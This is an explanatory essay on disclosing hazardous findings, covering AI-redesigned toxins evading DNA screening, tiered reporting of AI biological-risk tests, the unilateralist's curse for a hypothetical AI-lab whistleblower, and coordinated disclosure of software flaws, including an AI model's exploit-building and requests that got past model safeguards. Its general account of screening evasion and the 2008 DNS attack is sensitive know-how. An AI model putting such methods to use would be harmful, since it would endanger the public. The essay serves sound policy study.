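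The first repair took a week or two, according to Wittmann. The researchers then tested redesigned versions of 72 toxins and viral proteins to see whether the repairs worked beyond the original example. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes 10 months of confidential work with outside partners. Around July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which now has more than 40 members, about the flaw and the updated software at the same time. The team released a preliminary paper that December, and *Science* published the final version in October 2025.

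Before the repairs, one screening program had missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to the *Science* paper. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the repaired programs caught an average of 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first describes a single program and the second is an average. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* adds that the team worked entirely on computers, so it is unclear whether the redesigned proteins would have been toxic.

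Keeping quiet for those months also carried a risk, because the AI tools were free and somebody else could have found the same flaw while most suppliers were unaware of it. The delay still seems justified. James Diggans of Twist told reporters that close to nobody has tried to produce malicious proteins, and an announcement in 2023 would have alerted any such person to the gap before suppliers could close it. The flu researchers had no similar repair to wait for, because no software update could protect people against a new virus.

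### Managed access to the withheld details

The team found it much harder to decide what to publish than to repair the flaw. Wittmann said they wrote a paper within a month, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include. Some experts they consulted wanted everything public so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint. The team withheld the most sensitive details and explained why, but the reviewers for *Science* asked for some of them.

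The authors chose managed access, which gives sensitive details only to vetted people who need them. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), runs the system. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, said the authors asked whether publishing each piece of data would add to the existing risk. As a result, the final paper contains a lot of information that the preliminary one left out. The authors sorted the rest into three tiers by how much it might help an attacker.

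A researcher who wants this material has to give her identity, affiliation and reason for asking. An expert committee reviews the request, and she signs an agreement with non-disclosure terms before she receives anything. If the committee refuses, it gives its reasons and she can reply. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently.

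This arrangement settles most of the questions the Geneva meeting left open, but IBBIS also has an easier job than a flu system would have had. Suppliers had already repaired the flaw, so a slow committee decision delays a research project, whereas during an outbreak it could delay a country's response. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this worry about a proposal to restrict some biological data according to how dangerous it is. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* would extend managed access to the design tools themselves, with tighter control of riskier tools and an effort to keep access fair.

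Microsoft led the study and pays for the system for deciding who may see the withheld data. Giving reasons for each refusal provides some protection against favouritism, but allowing appeals to an outside body would be better. Managed access also does not stop another team that makes the same discovery from publishing everything.

### Reporting tiers for AI models

AI companies face the same choice when they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They usually publish some of the results in an accompanying report, often called a system card. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests how much to include, using three tiers. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

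The public tier covers the question the company asked, the general field of biology, the type of test, the people who took part, the main results and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other AI developers and established researchers, may also see a middle tier, which contains a full description of the feared attack, the detailed methods and the techniques testers used to get the best performance from the model. Only people responsible for reducing the risk should see the private tier, which contains specific weaknesses in a model, private test questions and training data. The Forum would allow a company to share a weakness more widely after repairing it, or after a fixed period such as 12 months.

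Suppose a company tests whether its model helps biology graduates plan something dangerous. Thirty volunteers use the model, and another 30 use only the internet. The company could report the finding at three levels of detail.

| Audience | What the company reports | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | "Volunteers with the model averaged 61% on our planning test. Those without it averaged 40%. The standard deviation was 20 points in each group. We rate the risk as high before safeguards." | Whether the difference could be luck, and whether the company then did what its safety policy requires |
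| Trusted networks | The same, with the full test, the marking scheme, the threat it is meant to represent and the way testers set up the model | Whether the test measures a real danger, whether the marking was fair, and whether another team gets the same result |
| Private | The same, with the exact requests that got past the model's safeguards | Whether the weakness is real, and whether the repair works |

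The public version lets readers check whether the result could be due to luck. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary, and from it a reader can calculate that the 21-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points. The difference is roughly four times its standard error, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. If the company had written only that the model "provides some assistance", nobody could have checked the result, and the public would have been no safer. But the public can't tell from these numbers whether a person who scores 61% could do any real harm, because that depends on the test, which only the trusted reviewers have seen.

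The Forum lets the amount of detail depend on the result. Some experts it consulted want companies to reveal more when they say a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can test the claim. When a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than an overall risk level. This is a sensible way to limit information hazards, but the public then learns least about the models it has the strongest reason to worry about. A sudden drop in detail would also tip off rivals, as the silence of American physicists tipped off Georgy Flerov. A company could avoid this by deciding before the test which figures it will publish regardless of the result.

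The tiers also mix two reasons for secrecy. The Forum says training data and some test methods should stay private because they could be misused and because they are proprietary. A reader who finds a gap in a report can't tell whether the company is protecting the public or its lead over competitors. Companies should say which reason applies to each omission, as SB 53 generally requires of large developers.

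### Who can criticise a vague result

Scientists normally find mistakes by reading one another's methods and repeating the work. They cannot do that when a report omits its methods, and a company could call its methods hazardous to hide a badly designed test. Vagueness also makes a true warning less convincing. Alexanian said that people who had read other papers about AI's biological risks found this one much more persuasive because it contained data.

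Vetted reviewers can criticise and reproduce a result without making it public. Anyone IBBIS approves can examine the withheld data and try to repeat the study. Vetted readers can also disagree with the people who wanted secrecy, as the participants at the Geneva meeting did when they read both versions of the flu papers in full and then publicly rejected the board's advice.

This reply depends on who the reviewers are and what they are allowed to say afterwards. A small group can miss errors, as Szilard and Enrico Fermi did in 1939. Reviewers who see everything may still disagree. The American board split 12 to 6 over whether to publish Fouchier's findings, but it published the vote and the reasons on each side. Outsiders could see how uncertain the experts were without learning how to alter the virus. AI companies that use vetted reviewers should let them publish their conclusions, including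 unfavourable ones, and limit any confidentiality agreement to the dangerous details.

A standard checklist would help readers who are not on the list of trusted people. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed one called STREAM, which specifies what an AI company should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three company reports from spring 2025, all published before the checklist. With such a checklist, a reader can at least notice that a company has not said who marked the answers, and ask why.

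The outside team that Dana's company promised and then waived could have acted as vetted reviewers. They could have privately repeated the attack on a copy of the control software, told the software's makers what to fix, and told the public only whether the model was safe to launch.

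## The horsepox paper and the unilateralist's curse

In 2012 two journals held back the bird flu papers while governments and virologists argued about them. There was no such pause for the paper on horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of the smallpox virus. A small team at the University of Alberta in Canada built the horsepox virus from made-to-order DNA in 2016, with money from the drug company Tonix. Two leading journals rejected the team's paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

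The biotechnology researcher Gregory Lewis asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which a group takes an action too often because any one of its well-meaning members can take it alone. An insider who knows something dangerous is often one of several people who could reveal it, so the curse may be a reason for her to keep quiet even when she thinks she should speak.

### How the paper reached print

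Horsepox does not make people ill, but the worry was that the same approach could produce smallpox. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign wiped it out, and hardly anyone is immune now. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the greatest risk came from the information in the horsepox paper, and that ordinary laboratory safety rules do not address it.

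David Evans, who led the team, sat on the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research. He told the committee about the virus in November 2016, after he had made it. Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist attending his first meeting, called it "a unilateral act", according to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). Evans replied that the organisation had known, because in 2015 he had told another of its working groups that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in making a pox virus.

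At *PLOS ONE*, a special committee of about half a dozen scientists discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks without consulting outside security experts. The chairman, Grant McFadden, studied pox viruses and knew Evans. He thought the paper only built on methods others had already published. Several outsiders wrote to the journal urging it not to publish, and one letter asked why the authors could not hold back some details while people discussed the matter.

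Noyce and Evans had a better defence than the word "unilateral" suggests. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), they wrote that they had obtained their university's approval and a legal review, and that four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the horsepox paper at their request. They argued that talented scientists did not need the paper as a blueprint, and that anyone without advanced training and uncommon facilities would still find the work hard. They wanted governments to control dangerous viruses rather than knowledge, and they hoped the research would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, agreed that such experiments would remain difficult after publication. Endy disagreed with McFadden about how new the methods were, but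 declined to say which parts worried him most.

The news did serve as a warning. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the American government and DNA suppliers began considering how to strengthen their checks on orders. But Tonix had announced the result in March 2017, ten months before the horsepox paper came out, so the warning didn't depend on the paper, and the journal was deciding only whether to add the details. Inglesby also objected to making the virus just to show that someone could, since the same reasoning would justify creating almost any new danger.

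*How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018) quotes an argument by Lewis, who asks readers to imagine 100 scientists who could each make horsepox. Each weighs the risks separately and in good faith, and the virus stays unmade only if all 100 decide against making it. Inglesby pointed out that journals are in the same position, because one acceptance is enough to publish a paper that many others have refused. Frédéric Joliot's decision to publish in 1939 had a similar effect on the physicists who were holding back their papers.

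The horsepox case fits this description only roughly. Evans told NPR that an American government laboratory would have given him natural horsepox for research, but he feared that old restrictions on the sample might stop Tonix from selling a vaccine made from it. A commercial motive is a different problem from an honest mistake about the public good. The fact that other people declined is some evidence that Evans was wrong, but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people considered the question and how they went about it.

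### The arithmetic of acting alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use a simple model of the problem. Suppose *N* people know the same secret. Disclosing it has a value *V*, which is negative if disclosure would do more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*. Each person's estimate equals *V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and she discloses the secret if her estimate is above zero. Estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, so nobody in the model is reckless or selfish.

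Suppose *V* is −1, so disclosure is a bad idea, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One person discloses by mistake only if her error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time, so she stays silent 84.1% of the time. The chance that five people all stay silent is 0.841⁵, or 42.2%, so the chance that at least one discloses is 57.8%. With twenty people, it is 96.8%.

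The outcome depends on the highest estimate in the group, and the highest of twenty estimates is usually further from the truth than the highest of five, even though nobody's judgement has got worse. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. The winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so experienced bidders bid less than they think it is worth.

People who share a secret can make a similar allowance by requiring a higher estimate before they disclose. For five people to be as safe together as one person is alone, each must have only a 3.4% chance of disclosing by mistake, which means acting only on an estimate above about 0.83 rather than above zero. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate the threshold that gives the best results overall, counting the good disclosures that caution would prevent. Assuming that the true value varies around zero,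 they get a threshold of 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. On either calculation, someone who shares a secret with several others needs noticeably stronger grounds for revealing it than someone who is the only one to know it. She also needs to know roughly how many others share it, which an insider may not know.

### When everyone has a veto

The same arithmetic works against disclosure when any one person can stop it. Suppose a safety researcher wants to publish a warning whose true value is +1, and her company requires approval from her manager, the head of research, a lawyer, the communications team and an executive. None of them wants to hide anything. Each estimates the warning's value to the public, with the same random error as before, and approves if the estimate is positive. Each approves 84.1% of the time, but all five approve only 42.2% of the time, so the company blocks a good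 warning 57.8% of the time.

The table compares five ways of deciding.

| Who decides | A harmful disclosure (−1) goes ahead | A good warning (+1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Any one of five | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Any one of five, with a bar of 0.83 | 15.9% | 1.5% |
| A majority of five | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 57.8% |

In the last row, a harmful disclosure gets through about once in 10,000 attempts, which would suit a company that mainly fears leaks, but most good warnings are blocked too. Real chains are probably worse than those in the table, because a company's lawyer looks for harm to the company and there may be nobody in the chain whose job is to look for harm from silence. Reviewers could correct for the number of vetoes, as bidders do, by refusing only when they think a warning is clearly harmful. It would be simpler to let most of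 them advise and have one person or a majority decide.

Bostrom and colleagues say the curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block an action, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. People who cite the curse against whistleblowers tend to omit this case.

### How AI insiders differ from the model

The curse is weaker within one team than in a group of the same size with independent errors. The five people in the model make independent errors, but five colleagues at an AI company will usually have read the same test report, and if it is wrong, they will all be wrong. If their errors are completely shared, the chance that at least one of them discloses by mistake goes back to 15.9%, the same as for one person. If half of the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source, the chance is about 41%.

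Agreement is also weaker evidence when people's judgments aren't independent. If five testers all trust the same faulty measurement, their agreement gives Dana, the hypothetical AI tester, little more than a single opinion. The scientists who approved the horsepox paper may have had this problem, since McFadden said that nearly everyone who works on pox viruses knows everyone else. An outsider with a different background would have been more useful than another virologist.

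The model also assumes that people lose nothing by speaking, but Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI. Penalties this heavy do much more than offset the curse, because they also block good warnings. Suppose that fear of such losses makes each of five insiders speak only when her estimate is above 2. The chance of a harmful disclosure drops to 0.7%, but a good warning now fails 42% of the time, even though nobody can veto it. If only one insider knows the secret, the warning fails 84% of the time.

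*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might have feelings, points out that people who are more willing to take risks will act alone more often and may carry out their plans less well. Heavy penalties for disclosure probably make this worse by leaving the decision to people who are unusually brave, angry or rich, qualities that don't make them better judges of whether a disclosure is wise.

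Employers decide who gets access, and they can hire people who share their optimism. People who lose confidence in a company often leave, as Kokotajlo did. The remaining staff may then all lean towards silence, contrary to the model's assumption that errors are equally likely in either direction. A safety team could instead lean towards disclosure, since the job attracts people who already expect AI to be dangerous. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between companies.

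The strongest reason for caution, similar to Judge Warren's in the Progressive case, is that nobody can take back a disclosure, while someone who has kept quiet can usually speak later. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release a technological hazard. Mistaken secrecy is often easier to correct. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) describe researchers who thought they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could treat, and who withheld its genetic sequence when they published in 2013. Other laboratories later tested the organism and contradicted the finding about antitoxins. The secrecy had slowed efforts to assess the danger but did not prevent the correction.

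A warning about the waived test will be much less useful once Dana's company launches its model in three weeks, because customers will already have the model. The unilateralist's curse may also apply to the launch. If five companies have models with the same ability, the first to release one may well be the company that most underestimates the danger.

### What the remedies ask of people who cannot talk

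Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act or block action alone, until the group's bias disappears. They describe three ways to do this.

The most obvious remedy is for the people who know the secret to deliberate, sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, so that those who have made a mistake may discover it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that this can be slow, that the people may be unable to identify one another, and that sharing the information may be the act in dispute. Dana can normally discuss the logs with teammates who have already seen them, though one of them may tell her manager. Her confidentiality agreement stops her from consulting a tester at a rival company who might have found the same thing, or a former colleague who understands the system better than she does.

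Outside advice is a partial substitute. Beri and Baker (2026) examined whistleblowers from 15 industries in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They concluded that a programme for AI should advise people who are considering a report, as well as offer protection, rewards and anonymous reporting. An adviser may not know whether an attack log is convincing, but can ask what would have to be true for the waiver to be innocent. Such checks can help a good deal. The essay on digital minds gives the example of ten organisations that each misjudge a tricky decision 10% of the time, so all ten get it right only about 35% of the time. If internal and external criticism cut each organisation's error rate to 3%, all ten would get it right about 74% of the time.

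An adviser who hears from several insiders can learn that they share a concern, which none of them could learn alone. A government office that received similar reports from three companies, for example, could tell each one that the concern was widespread without identifying the others.

People can use the next remedy without talking to each other. Each person supposes that her decision determines whether the information gets out, and asks what she could infer from that. Her decision matters only if nobody else discloses, perhaps because all the others have considered the same question and decided against it. In that case she is probably the one who is mistaken, and should keep quiet.

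*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that this reasoning is circular. If everyone follows it, everyone stays silent whatever they believe. Nobody can then infer their opinions from their silence, so each person should go back to trusting her own. One stable solution is for people who favour disclosure to disclose only some of the time, at random. With 15 people who are each right 75% of the time, and with both kinds of mistake equally bad, someone who favours disclosure should disclose with a probability of about 15%.

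On these assumptions, a harmful disclosure happens about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own opinion. A good disclosure fails to happen about 18% of the time. A majority vote would get either case wrong less than 2% of the time. The gap between these figures is a fair measure of what a group loses when its members cannot talk to each other, although nobody would seriously tell an employee to decide at random whether to issue a public warning.

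The last remedy is to defer to the group in what one does, while keeping one's own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues note that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, although it wouldn't correct that person's mistakes. More sensibly, people can follow an existing law or custom, set up a new procedure, or hold a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers together, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar, California, the following February.

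Following a law is the easiest of these for people under confidentiality agreements, because they can all do it without meeting. California's SB 53 already specifies which officials some insiders may approach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the parties to an agreement settle in advance what a protected whistleblower may pass on. She could describe a violation in general terms and give investigators enough information to follow up, but could not hand over models, data or code outside a secure system. The proposal also has all employees visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that visit length doesn't reveal who had something to report. With a rule like this, people make the hardest judgement, about how much detail is too much, before any particular secret is at stake.

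A vote is harder because somebody has to list the voters, describe the question without revealing the secret and keep the voters' names private. A company could do all this, but employees might reasonably doubt that the ballot was secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who cannot vote should imagine how a vote would go and act on the result. To do that, Dana has to know what her colleagues think, and if they hide their worries, she will probably underestimate how many of them share hers.

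### Does the curse excuse silence?

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the awkward case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with the clearance to read them presumably thought that leaking was wrong, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the documents published. They also suspect that people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the others.

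*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further, arguing that loyalty, habitual conformity, and punishments ranging from lost promotions to prison already discourage people from acting alone, so a principle of conformity would mostly add to the pressure. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the curse may have done more good than harm in the past by offsetting excessive deference. I think one reader's comment on the essay makes the better point about Ellsberg: many of the officials who would have voted against him had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers revealed, so they were hardly impartial judges of the common good. By the same reasoning, whoever marked Dana's test "waived" should not get a vote on whether she reports it.

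The objection succeeds when other people stay silent for reasons other than their opinion of the disclosure, such as not having seen the evidence or being too frightened to act on it. Suppose Dana sets her bar at 0.83 because four colleagues know what she knows, but all four are too afraid to speak, whatever they think. A good warning then gets out 57% of the time. It would have got out 84% of the time if she had ignored the curse and trusted her own estimate.

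It also succeeds when someone will check the claim before anything irreversible happens. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should pass it on even if she is too optimistic, because later trials exist to catch her mistake. A confidential report to a regulator is similar. If Dana is wrong about the waiver, an investigator can ask the company for the missing test and close the file, though her mistake would waste some time and perhaps create unfair suspicion.

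But Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. The objection fails when many people hold the information, a stranger could use it at once, and nobody can take it back after release. In those cases the usual pressure to conform is useful, and an insider who feels sure that publication is right should remember that the most mistaken person in the group would feel sure too. Dana can report the waived test to the California Attorney General on her own judgement, but she should not share the attack logs any further unless someone who understands them and has no stake in the launch agrees.

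## Coordinated disclosure of software flaws, from the 2008 DNS flaw to AI labs

The team that repaired DNA screening borrowed its procedure from computer security, where it is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The agreed period between private notice and publication is called an embargo. In 2008 the consultant Dan Kaminsky found a DNS flaw that affected so many products that their makers had to share a single embargo.

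### Kaminsky's flaw and the joint repair

The domain name system (DNS) works like a telephone directory for the internet. When someone types google.com, a DNS server looks up the site's numerical address and stores it for a while. An attacker could try to send the server a forged address, but it had to arrive before the genuine answer and carry the right identification number, which the attacker had a one in 65,536 chance of guessing. If the attempt failed, the attacker might have to wait days until the server looked up that name again.

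Kaminsky avoided the wait by asking about pages that did not exist, since he could invent a new one after every failure and try again at once. When a server accepted his forged answer about an invented page, it also accepted his false information about the company's whole domain. Davis (2008) reports in *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web* that Kaminsky needed less than ten seconds to take over a server running the most common DNS software. A criminal could have used the method to redirect a bank's customers to a fake site or to read a company's email.

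Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, whose organisation distributed that software, and Vixie warned him never to repeat it over a mobile phone. On 31 March 2008, 16 people from Microsoft, Cisco and the main designers of DNS software met at Microsoft's headquarters. Some had flown in from Europe without knowing why. They agreed to write patches in secret and release them together on 8 July, because a patch from one company would have alerted attackers to the flaw in the others' products. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at a conference on 6 August, which would give network operators four weeks to install the patches.

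The patches meant an attacker also had to guess a second number, which reduced the chance of a correct guess to about one in four billion. They made every kind of forgery harder, so studying them did not directly reveal Kaminsky's trick. But they did show that something was badly wrong, and Kaminsky said so publicly while withholding the details.

Many security professionals did not believe Kaminsky. One network administrator wrote that administrators could not tell their executives to "trust Dan". The doubts were reasonable, since experts had known about DNS forgery for years and Kaminsky had a conference talk to promote. On 9 July he briefed three respected experts, including a critic, Thomas Ptacek, who promised to keep the secret until the talk. Ptacek then told his readers that the discovery was real.

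The secret lasted another 12 days. Halvar Flake, a researcher whom Kaminsky had not briefed, published a guess at the flaw. According to Bitdefender, one of the briefed experts then confirmed that Flake was right. In the Progressive case, too, an insider had confirmed an outsider's guess. On 21 July, Ptacek's company posted a full description on its website. Ptacek said he had prepared it for the day of the talk and that its release was an accident. About a week later, an attacker used the method to redirect some AT&T customers in Texas from google.com to a fake page.

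The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Lesson From the DNS Bug*, published on Schneier on Security, that the secret could not last because too many people knew it and others were clever enough to work it out from the general idea. The vendors had kept it for more than three months, but the details came out within 13 days once the public knew that a flaw existed. The embargo was still worthwhile, because the patches were ready by then and hundreds of millions of users were protected by 6 August. If Kaminsky had given the same vague warning in March, attackers might have worked out the flaw before anyone could repair it. His private briefing quickly persuaded the sceptics, but it also gave the secret to the person whose company leaked it.

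### Why researchers set deadlines

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 describes how companies should receive reports of flaws and tell users about repairs, but sets no fixed deadline. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC), which passes reports between researchers and companies, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, became known for a 90-day deadline.

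Researchers set disclosure deadlines because a software company pays for the repair while its customers bear most of the risk of delay. Without a deadline, the company could ask the researcher to keep quiet and do nothing for years. The researcher can't order a repair, but she can threaten to publish the flaw, and if the threat works, she seldom has to publish before the flaw is repaired.

Publication can give attackers a method they may not have had. The case for accepting that danger depends on how likely they are to find the flaw anyway. If the chance is 2% a month, the risk that they find it during a 90-day embargo is about 6%, which may be acceptable if the time allows a careful repair. If the chance is 20% a month, the risk is 49% over 90 days, compared with 20% over 30 days.

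AI has made it more likely that different people will independently find the same flaw. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic, two major finders of flaws, announced shorter disclosure deadlines within three days of each other. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives Project Zero's new schedule, and *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) gives Anthropic's.

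| Who publishes | Normal deadline after the first report |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days |
| Anthropic, for reports made before 1 January 2027 | 90 days |
| Anthropic, for reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 days for others |

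Project Zero is moving gradually because software companies warned that a sudden change would expose users to flaws nobody had time to fix. They also said a harsh deadline could make them fix Project Zero's discoveries ahead of worse flaws that others had reported, or give up trying to meet the deadline.

The two organisations disagree about how long to wait after a patch is released before publishing full technical details. Anthropic normally waits 30 days so that users can install the patch. Project Zero has dropped its own 30-day wait because, as Silvanovich argues, attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, and the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's own tests support Silvanovich's argument. In one, its model turned patched flaws in Linux into a complete attack in under a day, for less than $2,000. A delay may still stop attackers who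 lack such a model, but that group is shrinking.

### The flaws Claude Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability alarmed American officials. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. When they asked it to turn flaws in Firefox into working attacks, it succeeded 181 times. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

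More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues could describe a few repaired ones in full, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They described others without naming the product or giving technical details, and acknowledged that this made their claims hard to check. As further evidence, they reported that human experts who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

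Anthropic first gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers in a programme called Project Glasswing. The original terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic changed the terms in May so that partners could share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure practices. The original rule may have kept attackers from learning about unpatched flaws, but it also limited what partners could tell outsiders who needed to defend themselves.

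On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. It had sent 3,225 of those reports without outside review, so some may be mistaken. Anthropic counts a flaw as "disclosed" as soon as the maintainer knows about it, which may be long before the public does.

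By late May, 1,596 flaws had been reported and 97 patched. The patched share has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,450. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and many of the maintainers who then have to write the patches are volunteers.

Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, counted ten flaws that had passed the 90-day limit without publication and 168 that would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had overdue high- and critical-severity flaws and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extra time may well be safer for users, but a deadline that the finder can quietly extend puts less pressure on a software maker,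 and nobody else could make Anthropic publish. Garrity could see the delay only because Anthropic keeps a public record of its findings.

### How a hash commitment works

That record is a ledger of hash commitments. A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its code alone, or to find two different files with the same code. Anthropic's April announcement used a version of the public standard SHA-3 that produces 56-character codes, and its ledger uses a version that produces 128-character codes.

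To make a commitment, Anthropic writes a document listing the affected project, the type of flaw, its location and the steps that reproduce it, as far as it knows them. It runs the document through the hash function and publishes only the code. When the embargo ends, Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can hash it and check that the codes match. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry shows only a code and a date until the maintainer has received the report. The entry then shows the flaw's severity, and adds the project's name when the disclosure window closes. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

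The method is unsafe for short or predictable texts. Suppose Dana, the hypothetical AI tester, publishes the hash of the sentence "The outside test was waived." Her employer could hash thousands of likely sentences and find the one that matches. She can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the sentence before computing the hash, and keeping the string secret until she reveals the sentence. With 64 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, there are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible strings, far too many to try.

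Most of Anthropic's documents are probably too detailed to guess, but some are short. *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026), an entry that Anthropic opened on 17 August, leaves several technical fields empty and describes the flaw in one sentence. Its eight-character identifier and its creation time, recorded to the second, would have made guessing harder, but a field of random characters would have protected it more reliably.

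Opening a commitment proves that the exact document existed by the time the code became public, but not that it existed any earlier. Anthropic dates the c-blosc2 commitment to 9 April from its own records, but the ledger first appeared on 22 May. The date of the codes in the April announcement is better supported, because anyone could have copied the codes that day.

A match also doesn't show that the document is true. Carlini and colleagues admit that before a reveal, the files behind their codes "could be empty". A match doesn't prove that the publisher found the flaw first, either. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 revealed flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

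A dishonest publisher could commit to a hundred predictions and reveal only those that came true. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash and by marking the ones it withdraws. But if it withdraws a commitment before revealing the flaw, the document stays hidden, so outsiders can't tell what the mistake was. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries when the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed. A zero-knowledge proof can prove more than a hash can without revealing the secret, as Google showed in 2026 with an attack it would not publish.

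A hash could help Dana preserve evidence, but it would not persuade anyone to delay her launch, because it is only a string of characters until she reveals the data behind it. She could compute a hash of the attack logs at work and give an investigator only the hash, leaving the logs where they are. If the investigator later obtains the logs from the company, the hash will show whether anyone has altered them. This avoids the trouble Mary Cafasso got into by copying too much. The hash won't help if the company deletes the logs, and Dana should ask a lawyer whether her contract covers even the hash.

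### Reporting flaws in AI models

Several proposals would extend coordinated disclosure to AI models themselves. Anthropic's undated statement *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process through which developers could tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so telling only one developer may leave the others exposed.

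In 2025 Shayne Longpre and others argued that the existing ways of reporting AI flaws were neither simple nor compatible with one another. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions, and researchers who had found a flaw in several companies' models often did not know where to report it. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres to which a company or agency could subscribe by topic, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama models. The paper also recommends protecting researchers who test models in good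 faith.

Software engineers can usually agree on whether a program has a flaw, but agreement is harder with AI. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. This broad definition lets people report dangers that no written rule covers, but it also lets a developer reply that the model is behaving as intended.

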